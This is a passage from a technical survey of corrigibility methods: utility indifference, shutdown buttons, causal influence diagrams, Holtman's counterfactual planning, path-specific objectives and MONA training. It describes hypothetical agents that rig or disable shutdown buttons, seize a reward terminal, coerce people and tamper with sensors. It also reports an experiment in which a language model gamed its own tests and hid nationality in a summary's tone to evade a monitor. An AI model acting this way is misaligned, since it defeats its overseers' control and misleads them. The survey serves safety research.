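Armstrong's detonator from 2010 already relied on a rare random event, a quantum measurement that stops the explosives from going off. In his forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a mistake in an earlier formula: it made the AI indifferent only on average. Suppose four worlds are equally likely. In two of them the explosives fail, with utilities 2 and 0, and in the other two they go off, with utilities 0 and 0. Adding 1 to each world with an explosion makes both averages equal to 1. If the AI then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, it is no longer indifferent, because the utility is 2 if the explosives fail and 1 if they go off. Armstrong therefore matched worlds that the AI could not tell apart before the measurement. The definition of an unriggable event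 guards against a similar problem by covering every history, not only the starting point.

Taylor's post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gives the shutdown button a random event for each of its positions. A die lands on side *a* with a tiny probability ε, on side *b* with the same probability, and otherwise on a third side. On *a*, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. On *b*, another mechanism presses it. On the third side nothing unusual happens, and people press the button or not as they choose. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is q · U_N on *a*, (1 − q) · U_S on *b* and 0 otherwise, where q is a constant between 0 and 1. The expected value is

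ε · [q · E(U_N | do(B = 0)) + (1 − q) · E(U_S | do(B = 1))].

This is the score of the agents with fixed weights, multiplied by ε. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the die produces the same behavior as the do-operator, including the bad bets and the incentive to stop people from resorting to bombs. The equality holds only if the die shares no causes with anything else in the model and the mechanisms affect only the button.

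The die helps with one objection to the stop-button design. So8res had worried that a capable agent might notice that no intervention ever occurs in the real world. With the die, interventions do occur, though rarely, and the agent can never be sure that it isn't in the middle of one. But the result of the roll must stay secret, because an agent that found out how the die had landed would, in almost every case, have nothing left to gain or lose.

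Taylor also writes that, before the button's state is settled, this agent would gather resources and put off important decisions, because it would soon know which utility function to use. That may be harmless in an office assistant, but people might not welcome it in a very powerful system.

Benja Fallenstein, whose 2014 objection Armstrong and O'Rourke cite, compared some indifferent agents, including the one with the lottery ticket and the rigged button, to owners of an "infinite improbability drive", the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. Making the rewards depend on a random event prevents this rigging, but only while the agent cannot influence the event.

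Suppose the signal from the button fails once in a million presses, and after a press the agent receives the average value of the cases in which somebody presses the button and the signal fails. The agent buys a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000, makes sure somebody presses the button, and builds a device that jams the signal if the ticket wins. Nearly every failed signal now comes with a winning ticket, so the agent values the ticket at about 999. Without the device, it would value the ticket at 1. Armstrong's original formula avoids this particular trick because it compares only worlds with the same history, and a ticket that has already lost stays lost whether or not the signal fails.

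### Acting as if an event were impossible

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for a related goal, making an agent behave as if some event Z could never happen. They compare two agents facing a coin toss. One is sure that the coin will land tails. The other has accurate beliefs but receives a constant reward if the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because its bet cannot change its reward if the coin lands heads.

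Their theorem generalises this. If Z is unriggable, an agent that maximises R while treating Z as impossible behaves the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

R′ = c · I_Z + (1 − I_Z) · R,

where c is any constant. The expected value of R′ is c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · E(R | not Z). The agent cannot change P(Z), so its policy matters only through the last factor, which is exactly what the disbelieving agent maximises. If Z were riggable, c would create the same incentives as a fixed payoff for shutdown.

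The commenter who compared Armstrong's indifferent AI to one with a false belief had suggested creating that belief directly, by setting the prior probability of every world with an explosion to zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong argued against this with several examples, including an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone reads them, and the designers make the oracle indifferent to whether this happens. If they did so by changing its beliefs, the oracle would see an event it considered impossible every time somebody read an answer. If they changed its utility function instead, it would see only what it expected.

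For the wristband robot, Z is "no human checks this customer". The robot then plans as if a human checks everybody. Under that assumption, every adult ends up with a wristband and no teenager does, so the bar brings in 1/2 per customer whatever the robot does. Going by looks costs 1/3 in fines, giving everyone a wristband costs 1/2 and asking for ID costs 1. The totals are 1/6, 0 and −1/2, so the robot goes by looks.

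But disbelief is a form of conditioning, so it has the same weaknesses. In the leave-or-rig example, an agent that disbelieves in button presses will rig the button, as the agent with the conditional correction did. The corresponding agent with accurate beliefs and c = 4 expects 4.5 from leaving the button alone and 7 from rigging it, so it makes the same choice, as the theorem guarantees.

Treating an event as impossible also changes the agent's beliefs about whatever causes that event, even if the agent cannot influence it. Suppose half of all concerts draw a young crowd, in which 80% of customers are too young to drink, and the other half draw an older crowd, in which 20% are. Managers check 1.8% of customers at concerts with a young crowd and 0.2% at the others, and the robot can't tell which kind of concert it is working at. Half of all customers are still too young to drink, and managers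 still check 1% of all customers.

A robot that treats "no check" as impossible reasons as if every customer were one whom a human had checked. Nine in ten checked customers are at concerts with a young crowd, so the robot plans as if 74% of customers were too young. It then gives a customer who looks like an adult only a 41% chance of being one, and refuses them a wristband. The operation do(check) would leave the mix of customers unchanged. Half of all customers, and two-thirds of those who look like adults, would still be adults, so the robot would give wristbands to customers who look like adults. The causal counterfactual has the same problem at the door as treating "no check" as impossible, since it also counts only the customers whom humans check.

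In the original example, customers are selected for checking purely by chance, so the agent learns nothing about the crowd from a check, and conditioning on the check gives the same result as intervening. This is another argument for Armstrong's quantum measurement. Its outcome has no causes for the agent to revise its beliefs about, so conditioning on it is as good as intervening. A designer who instead picks a convenient rare event, such as a power cut or an inspection, has to find out what else tends to happen at the same time.

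### Whose probabilities count

All of these methods use probabilities, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world. If the agent's estimates differ from the true probabilities, they advise calculating with the agent's estimates, because an incentive depends on what the agent expects to happen.

Suppose the designers calculate I_Y for the robot using the correct estimate that looks are reliable two times in three, while the robot believes they are reliable nine times in ten. For a customer who looks like an adult, the designers' indicator is 2/3. The robot expects that asking for ID will raise the indicator to 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lower it to 0. It therefore expects asking to raise the indicator to 0.9 on average, which makes Y riggable from the robot's point of view. Using the robot's estimate for both numbers would remove the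 incentive, though the robot would still be wrong about its customers.

The correction term from the earlier designs depends on expectations in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke use it to move an agent from one reward to another. When the robot finishes at the door, the correction cancels everything it expects to earn at the bar, so only the fines affect how it hands out wristbands. The robot would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the correction from its own program, which makes the arrangement unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected earnings, so that the agent keeps a small stake in them. Going by looks then earns ε/2 − 1/300, and giving everyone a wristband earns 199ε/200 − 1/200. Giving everyone a wristband earns more once ε exceeds 1/297, so the stake has to be very small.

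An agent can also be indifferent to its own interruption and still benefit from another agent's. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, imagines two self-driving cars that will race in a warm country but train on a track where ice sometimes forms. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because the one that stays on the road wins.

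His solution extends the correction to both cars whenever either one's reward changes. Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning, but would be certain to win if it forced its rival onto the ice. The correction subtracts 0.6 from its reward and adds 0.6 to its rival's, so neither gains nor loses by the manoeuvre. A commenter objected that designers would need to know a lot about every agent, and that an agent who joined later could upset the balance.

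Each car's correction is the difference between the expected reward if both cars had kept their old goals and the expected reward if both now pursue their new ones. Both expectations assume that the cars drive optimally for those goals, which they may not actually do. Armstrong says the conditional bars in his formula encode "a whole theory of counterfactuals", but he doesn't specify that theory or define optimal driving when each car's best move depends on the other's.

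## Cutting causal paths in the agent's planning model

Correction terms and unriggable events change an agent's reward. A designer can also edit the causal diagram the agent plans with, removing the arrows through which it could gain reward by controlling its button.

### A path from decision to utility

Carey and Everitt used causal influence diagrams, which have extra nodes for decisions and utility, for causal indifference. These diagrams can also show which variables an agent might benefit from controlling. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it decides.

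*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives such a diagram for a system that recommends posts and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user with moderate opinions clicks on 5 posts a day if shown calm posts and 4 if shown polarising ones. Polarising posts make the user's opinions extreme, and a user with extreme opinions clicks on 8 polarising posts a day. The best policy is to show polarising posts, which gets 8 clicks. To find out how much of this comes from changing the user's opinions, we keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing calm posts. The clicks fall from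 8 to 4, so the system gains by influencing opinions.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let U(X_d) be the agent's utility when X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows from the actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E(U(X_d) | observations) ≠ E(U | observations).

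U(X_d) is a nested counterfactual, because one sub-model supplies the value of X that one then sets in another.

An agent can have such an incentive on X only if the diagram contains a directed path from its decision through X to its utility. If there is no such path, then either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect the utility. In the first case, X_d is the same as X, so substituting it changes nothing. In the second, X could take any value without changing the utility. Either way, U(X_d) equals U for every setting of the background variables, so the two expectations are equal. This holds whatever the functions in the model are, so this graphical test works even if nobody knows them.

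Everitt and colleagues show only that, for every diagram with such a path, some choice of functions produces an incentive, so a path alone does not prove that one exists. If the warehouse robot gets 10 for a day's work and also 10 for shutting down, there is a path from its action through the button to its utility, but it gains nothing by influencing the button. Utility indifference also leaves the path in place, and its correction term makes both outcomes worth the same to the agent. An indifferent agent therefore has the same diagram as one that tries to control its button.

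Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommender's objective. A separate model, trained on the user's original opinions, predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the system is rewarded for the predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The path through the user's changed opinions no longer reaches the utility. In the example, calm posts now score 5 and polarising posts 4, so the system shows calm ones. The prediction has to be about the original user, though. If the model has learned from people who had already read a run of polarising posts, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to leave out.

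The test does not show how strong an incentive is. If users with extreme opinions clicked on 5.01 polarising posts instead of 8, the original system's gain from polarising them would fall from 3 to 0.01, but the diagram would be the same. The test also depends on having the right diagram, and Everitt and colleagues note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in such diagrams.

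Cutting the causal path removes the system's incentive to control users' opinions, but it does not prevent side effects. Suppose users with moderate opinions click on 6 polarising posts rather than 4. The redesigned system's best policy is then to show polarising posts, because it expects 6 clicks based on the user's original opinions, and the user's opinions become extreme every time.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, since it starts from a given diagram and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. The paper itself aims to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether its behavior changes. The distinction is fair, because the analysis applies to an agent that is optimal for the diagram, and someone still has to check whether a real system resembles such an agent.

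An agent should respond when somebody presses its shutdown button, but its planning model should contain no causal path from its decision through the button to its utility. The do-operator breaks that path by deleting the arrows into the button, so in the model the agent's decision has no effect on whether the button is pressed. Deleting the arrows out of the button breaks the path equally well, but in that model pressing the button has no effect.

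### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designs agents for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. He describes each agent with two diagrams. The learning diagram shows the real world in which the agent acts and the growing record of its observations. At each step, a learning system turns this record into a function that predicts how the world responds to actions. The planning diagram defines a planning model, which starts from the present state, uses this function to predict later states and adds a reward for each step. The agent finds the best policy in the planning model, takes that policy's first action in the real world, and then builds a new planning model.

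An ordinary agent's planning model is the best available forecast. Holtman deliberately makes the model wrong in chosen places and calls the result counterfactual planning. In his simplest example, the agent keeps acting indefinitely, but its planning model ends after N steps. The agent therefore never starts a project whose benefits would all come more than N steps later, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret.

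His agent with a stop button has an operating mode, either "go" or "stop". In the learning diagram, a press switches the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning diagram has no operating mode. When the agent plans, it may correctly predict that people will press the button, but it also predicts that it will keep working afterwards, so it has no direct reason to use resources to prevent the press. When someone presses the button, the agent's program overrides the plan and makes it stop, without any reward for stopping.

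In the terms used earlier, the agent plans in the sub-model do(mode = go). This intervenes one step later than do(B = 0), at the point where a press takes effect. On LessWrong, So8res and Armstrong had considered intervening at the same point. The agent therefore has the weakness they found, which is that it accepts bad deals that pay off only if it keeps running.

Two automatic triggers use the same mechanism. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case the people in charge can no longer stop it themselves. The other stops it when the expected utility of its own plan exceeds a limit, which Holtman treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. The planning model omits both triggers, so the agent has no direct incentive to disable them.

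A common objection is that the triggers stand in the way of the agent's reward, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will want to remove them. Holtman replies that this confuses the agent in the planning model with the one in the real world. Only the first has that reward function. The second could also be described as a reward maximiser, but its reward would have to be 1 for doing exactly what its program prescribes and 0 for anything else. This reply works for an agent that actually computes its actions using the planning model. It is less reassuring about a system that has only learned to imitate such an agent, because training may instil general habits that the formula does not contain, as So8res argued about the stop-button design.

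### Ten paperclips or 10 to the power 10,000

People rarely get a reward function right the first time, so Holtman considers an agent with an input terminal through which its owners can send it an improved reward function while it runs. In both versions of the agent, the current function counts new paperclips. In this step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that always gives a reward of 10^10000.

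The first version plans with an accurate model of the terminal, in which the terminal's signal at each step determines the reward for that step.

| Action | Reward now | Next reward, accurate model | Next reward, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Type in the new function | 0 | 10^10000 | up to 10 |

The first agent takes over the terminal at once. It would do so even if it had to fight its owners and had only a 1% chance of winning, because 1% of 10^10000 is still 10^9998.

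For the second version, Holtman edits the planning diagram. He moves most of the arrows that started from the terminal's later signals so that they start from its present signal, and he deletes the arrows from the signals to the planned actions. Every later reward in the plan therefore comes from the function the terminal shows now, and the diagram no longer has a path from the agent's action through a future signal to a reward. Typing in the new function gains nothing at the next step and loses 10 paperclips at this one, so the agent makes paperclips.

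The agent never plans for a change in its function, but it still obeys its terminal. If the owners send a new function, the next planning model starts from the new signal, and the agent pursues the new goal from then on.

Holtman defines indifference by a similar replacement. An agent is indifferent to a variable X in its planning diagram if replacing X's mechanism with any other leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. This is always true when the agent's decisions can affect X but no path leads from X to a reward. Deleting every reward from the diagram would always produce indifference, but it would also leave the agent with no reason to do its job. It is harder to cut the unwanted paths while keeping the useful ones.

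He avoids Pearl's do notation because he finds it unsuited to the complex models he wants to define, though he says his diagrams amount to the same system of causal models and counterfactuals. He also wants to stay out of the dispute over Pearl's account of evidence, since his models specify agents and are not theories about the world. The notation would be awkward here because do(x) changes a variable for everything that depends on it, whereas rerouting works on one arrow at a time. For example, a designer could make future rewards depend on the present signal while the rest of the model still responds to future signals.

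### The car factory with a balancing term

Holtman first tried to suppress such incentives with a correction term, or balancing term. His earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tests one on the car factory agent described above. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press its button. After that, it earns more by building electric cars at 1 each. Each run lasts 25 steps. At each step, the agent builds 10 cars, or builds 9 petrol cars and lobbies for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6.

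Without the term, the agent lobbied for delay. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never came within the 25 steps. When each act delayed it by 5 steps, the agent needed to lobby only about once every five steps. A higher reward for electric cars after the press could stop this, but only if the amount was exactly right. At 2 per car, the agent built cars and did not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

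The price of 2 works because a step then brings in 20 both before and after the press, but only 18 with lobbying. The balancing term produces this equality automatically. A planning model that uses the present reward function for all future steps gives the same comparison, 20 against 18, with no need to calculate compensation.

In 2020 Holtman generalised the factory design to an agent with an input terminal, still using a balancing term. According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly as his counterfactual planner does, but its construction is more opaque. He needed dense proofs for safety properties that one can read directly off the edited diagram. He had also spent some time trying to draw balancing terms as causal influence diagrams, but his earlier diagrams did not show the indifference in their structure. One would expect this, because a balancing term does not remove any path.

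The factory simulations also tested how well an agent protects its reward function. When the agent could change what it earned for electric cars before the press, it was indifferent to values up to 1.5, which would not have altered its choices, and refused values of 2 or more. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to overcome the balancing term from 6 petrol cars to 5,006. But a large penalty may also lead the agent to divert resources to elaborate defenses against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites, and it lets someone who threatens to alter the reward function extort 2 cars from the agent even if the threat is barely credible.

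### Direct and indirect incentives

Cutting the path from the button to the agent's operation removes what Holtman calls the direct incentive to control the button. But the button is also a physical object that people know about, and it can still affect the agent's reward in other ways.

Suppose the agent considers threatening to kill everybody who refuses to help it make paperclips. In its planning model, the button cannot stop it. But the people in the model are accurate copies of real people, so they believe the button can stop the agent, and they will take the threat more seriously if they can't reach it. The agent's plan therefore begins by blocking access to the button. This causal path runs from the agent's action through people's beliefs to the number of paperclips, and Holtman deleted none of its arrows.

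Holtman offers two replies. First, the agent's plan gains nothing from trying to block the button if the people in the planning model always reach it first, so overseers should watch for this move and act quickly. Second, a plan with a good chance of coercing everybody has a very high expected utility, which may trigger the power limit before the agent acts. He concedes that if the expected utility stays within the limit, the agent has become unsafe.

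The input terminal has a similar weakness. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still use the metal to make paperclips or the electronics as spare parts. This is a version of Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with no use for its button will tend to remove it. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap and spare parts close by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get materials. This arrangement has to exist in the real world, and the learning system has to reproduce it in the planning model.

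People in the planning model also react to the effects of the edit. They type corrections into the terminal and nothing happens, and in simulations from 2020 they ended up physically attacking the agent. Real people with a working terminal have no such reason to attack, but an agent that expects an attack has a reason to prepare for one. Taylor made this point about people who resort to bombs when a button won't go down.

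If the planning model is detailed enough for designers to edit its contents directly, they could give the people in it powerful weapons to deter the agent from starting fights. Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous, because the people who attack it in its plans would be better armed. He prefers to delete some real weapons from the model so that the agent never prepares against them. The stop button can be seen as one such weapon.

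An agent whose reward is the number that a paperclip sensor sends to its processor might raise that number by altering the sensor or the processor. Holtman first caps the reward at a generous estimate of what the agent could produce without tampering, say 5,000 paperclips a step. Let B be the most total reward the agent could then earn. He surrounds the sensor and the processor with alarms, and sets a penalty of 200B for each step with a detected intrusion. A plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection gains at most B and has an expected penalty of at least 0.01 · 200B = 2B, so the agent rejects it. A much larger penalty would lead the agent to build defenses around the alarmed areas, which could endanger bystanders.

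He adds a decoy in case the agent finds an easy way to fool the alarms. The decoy is a button worth more than B, behind an alarm with a smaller penalty than the others. An agent that can get past the alarms will press the decoy first, which shuts the agent down. The planning model leaves out the shutdown, so the agent does not anticipate it.

The agent may still build a helper without a stop button, because adding one would not produce more paperclips in its plan. The power limit applies to what the agent and its helpers can achieve together, so it may stop the agent before the helper is finished. If the limit takes effect only afterwards, the helper keeps running. The same problem arose with the agent that wrote software for heavy machinery, and Holtman describes it as unsolved.

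Editing the planning model can also make the agent plan for situations its data doesn't cover. Holtman adapts Armstrong's oracle, an AI that only answers questions, so that it plans as if people always see a blank screen. It then has no incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. But the real screen is never blank, so there is no data on how people respond to a blank one. Armstrong's version produces such data by occasionally erasing an answer at random. Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people read the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little as a blank screen would have. Even a good forecast may be of limited use if people respond to a blank screen by asking a second oracle.

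All these arguments hold only if the learning system cannot restore an arrow the designer has removed. Holtman recommends several independent safeguards for any powerful agent, and does not claim that his methods reduce the risk to zero.

### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

Freezing a signal at its present value suits a terminal, which changes only when somebody types, but a user's opinions often change for ordinary reasons, and a good recommender should adapt to those changes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding an action only for the effects that do not pass through a variable such as the user's opinions.

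A variable is called delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be impossible or unethical to rank them. The hardware that stores an agent's reward function is another, since a modified function might no longer penalize the modification. An asset's price may also be delicate, because deliberately influencing it could be illegal market manipulation.

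Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The path-specific objective values a at

E(U under action a, with Z as it would have been under ā).

The goal is now the nested counterfactual from the definition of an incentive. If the default is to show calm posts, the recommender's expected clicks are 5 for calm posts and 4 for polarising ones, because it evaluates polarising posts using the moderate opinions the user would have after seeing calm posts. In this calculation, no arrow leads from the recommender's decision to the user's opinions, so by the graphical test it has no incentive to control them.

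In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short route. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it assigns that route no value and takes the long one.

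The agent still adapts if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. In one version, it makes a random move one time in ten, so it sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short way on purpose. Its average score is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each time it barges. The ordinary agent, which barges every time, would score −1 after the same deduction. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. However, an agent with no interest in where the person is also has no reason to pull them out of the water.

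The most principled way to set the default is to simulate how Z would develop under a trusted policy. If that is too hard, a designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. The policy counterfactual for the wristband robot simulates the trusted policy "always ask for ID", while Holtman's agent with the edited terminal holds the terminal's signal fixed at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that their framework covers several earlier proposals of both kinds, and that all of these rely on an assumption nobody had stated.

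The method assumes that the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it do it little harm. A puzzle box is stable in this sense, because it comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. People's political beliefs may also be stable to some extent, since they already withstand many influences. Stability is hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it.

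It fails in their second experiment. Neural networks recommend articles to ten types of simulated user, and the best networks periodically replace the worst. Users click more on topics they like, and they come to like whatever topics they see. All three choices of default slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when articles were chosen at random. An accurate recommender shows users more of the topics they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not the recommender gains from the change.

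Removing an incentive to control something also removes any incentive to protect it. Suppose a third route to the ice cream earns 2 and knocks the person into the river on the way. The path-specific agent takes it, because its objective is calculated as if the person were still standing on the path. The causally indifferent chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it flattered its users to prolong conversations. A penalty for knocking people over would fix this example, but the method is meant for variables that nobody knows how to reward or penalise correctly.

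The objective is also hard to estimate. Suppose today's posts affect how loyal a user is, and loyalty affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. To value the posts, one must predict the clicks from the user's loyalty after the actual posts, and the opinions from the same user's loyalty after the default posts. No experiment can show one user in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step, and that estimating them requires either a simulator or further assumptions. Designers also have to draw the right diagram, observe at least part of the delicate variable, and decide on ethical grounds what counts as delicate. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive if it does not depend on the agent's action, but it may make the agent perform worse.

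### Training language models one step at a time

Researchers have since applied causal influence diagrams to language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) draws one for an agent deciding whether to run code, with arrows from the decision to helpfulness and to safety. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) studies the models underlying these diagrams for use in economics and computer science.

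Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the path test to design a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including reward at later steps. It may therefore learn to set up a trick at one step that earns reward at a later one. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it will be later. Like Holtman's agent with a short planning horizon, the system gains nothing from later rewards, but the overseer's rating still takes later effects into account.

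The diagram for ordinary training has paths from each action through all later states to later rewards. The MONA diagram lacks these paths, so the agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. The agent could still benefit from misleading the overseer who gives the approval.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, even though each step was rewarded in the same way as in ordinary training.

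In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to encode it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. To confirm this, the researchers intervened on the real inputs by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's decisions did not change.

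MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It also rules out good plans that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

The method also fails if the approval depends on what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in its tone. It had no later reward to aim for, but its summary could again affect its reward through the frozen copy's decision.

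## Where the causal model comes from and when an intervention is well defined

In the loan experiment, the frozen copy created a path from the summary to its reward that is missing from the MONA diagram, so anyone who relied on the diagram would have misjudged the incentive. The other designs also depend on a causal diagram, and so far someone has just supplied it.

The expression do(B = 0) is meaningful only if the model has a variable for the button. A programmer can declare one in a hand-written model, but a system that learns from camera images may have no internal variable that corresponds to the button alone. The arrows around the variable must also be right. If a designer draws the arrow between danger and button backwards, the model still fits the records, but its value for E(V | do(B = 0)) is 8.66 instead of −1. Somebody must also be able to change the button's mechanism without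 changing the others. Suppose the button shares a fuse with the robot's brakes, and the only way to disable the button is to pull the fuse. The sub-model then describes a robot with a dead button and working brakes, which nobody can produce without rewiring the robot.

### What the records settle

Even a designer with the right diagram has to get the probabilities from somewhere. Suppose the programmers have records of 1,000 days that match the danger-and-button model exactly. If they recorded danger as well as presses and values, they can sort the days by danger, average the unpressed days within each group, and weight each group by its share of all days:

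E(V | do(B = 0)) = Σ P(d) · E(V | d, B = 0) = 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1.

This procedure, called adjustment, works because among days with the same level of danger, only the programmers' errors of judgement determine whether the button is pressed. These errors affect the day's value only through the button, so the unpressed days in each group are a fair sample of that group.

An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the probabilities of the recorded variables determine its value. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* that every effect is identifiable in a diagram without hidden common causes. But the records must also contain the relevant cases. The figure of −100 comes from just 10 days on which the programmers missed a danger. If they had missed fewer, there would be less data on what the robot does in danger when nobody stops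 it, and if they had missed none, there would be no such data.

Now suppose nobody recorded danger. The records show 810 unpressed days worth 10, 10 unpressed days worth −100, and 180 days with a press, worth 0. They do not show how many of those 180 days were dangerous. If the dangerous share was q, then

E(V | do(B = 0)) = 7.1 + 0.18 · (10 − 110q) = 8.9 − 19.8q.

If the programmers pressed only on safe days, the answer is 8.9, and if they pressed only on dangerous days, it is −10.9. Every value in between fits the records equally well, including the true value of −1, and a million more days of similar records would not narrow the range. Engineers could narrow it with an experiment in which they disconnected the button on randomly chosen days. The average value of those days would approach −1, but on one in ten of them the robot would run into danger with no working button.

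The range is finite only because a day without a press is always worth 10 or −100. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines consider two variables that are linearly related and may have hidden common causes. Any correlation between the two variables is compatible with one having an effect of any size on the other.

### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, is a general method for getting from do-expressions to ordinary probabilities. It has three rules, and the diagram shows when each applies:

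1. One may add or drop an observation if, after the intervention and given everything else one knows, it carries no information about the outcome.
2. One may replace an intervention on a variable with an observation of it if nothing connects the variable to the outcome except the variable's own effects, given everything else one knows.
3. One may drop an intervention if it has no effect on the outcome, again given everything else one knows.

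For the robot, one first splits the expectation by danger:

E(V | do(B = 0)) = Σ P(d | do(B = 0)) · E(V | d, do(B = 0)).

The button has no effect on danger, so the intervention drops out of the first factor, leaving P(d). Once we know whether there is danger, the button is connected to the day's value only through its own effect, so B = 0 can replace do(B = 0) in the second factor. The result is the adjustment formula. If the programmers had also recorded the weather, and it affected the day's value only by causing danger, we could leave the weather out of any expression that already includes danger.

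Huang and Valtorta (2012) prove in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that these rules can reduce every identifiable effect to an expression with only observational quantities. So if danger is hidden, no cleverer derivation can express the effect in those quantities. Shpitser and Pearl extend the result to effects that also depend on an observation, such as the expectations that the two subagents with a veto maximise. However, *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) defines completeness separately for each identification problem, and according to its title, the rules are incomplete for the broader problem of universal identifiability.

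All of this assumes that somebody already has the diagram. Algorithms can recover parts of a diagram from data if every independence in the data reflects the diagram's structure rather than two influences that happen to cancel. When the data don't settle a question, the algorithms that Spirtes and Scheines describe return "can't tell". The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this approach suits the problems he works on. In his experience everything is connected to everything else, so there are few independences to find.

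### What a robust agent must have learned

Nobody could draw a complete causal diagram for an AI system that acts in the open world, but the system might learn one itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment.

The theorem is about an agent that has a known utility function and makes one decision. The changes are interventions that alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it at a constant, shifting it or swapping yes and no, as well as random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every such change, in almost all environments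 the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the agent's utility can be worked out from its choices.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. As an illustration, suppose a robot decides each morning whether to go out. Going out is worth 10 on a safe day and −100 on a dangerous one, and staying in is worth 0. An observer knows these values but not p, the probability of danger. The observer tells the robot that engineers will remove any danger with probability q and otherwise do nothing. The expected value of going out is then 10 − 110(1 − q)p. If the robot starts going out once q exceeds 1/11, the observer can infer that p is 0.1. The observer can then find the threshold again while engineers keep the floor dry. If the inferred probability of danger changes, the wetness of the floor affects the danger.

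A robot with some regret switches decisions near the right point but not exactly at it, so the observer's estimates are slightly off. Richens and Everitt show that the errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though weak arrows may go undetected. The exceptions that "almost all" allows for are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the outcomes and not their average. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret policies for all these changes and for any utility function over the same variables.

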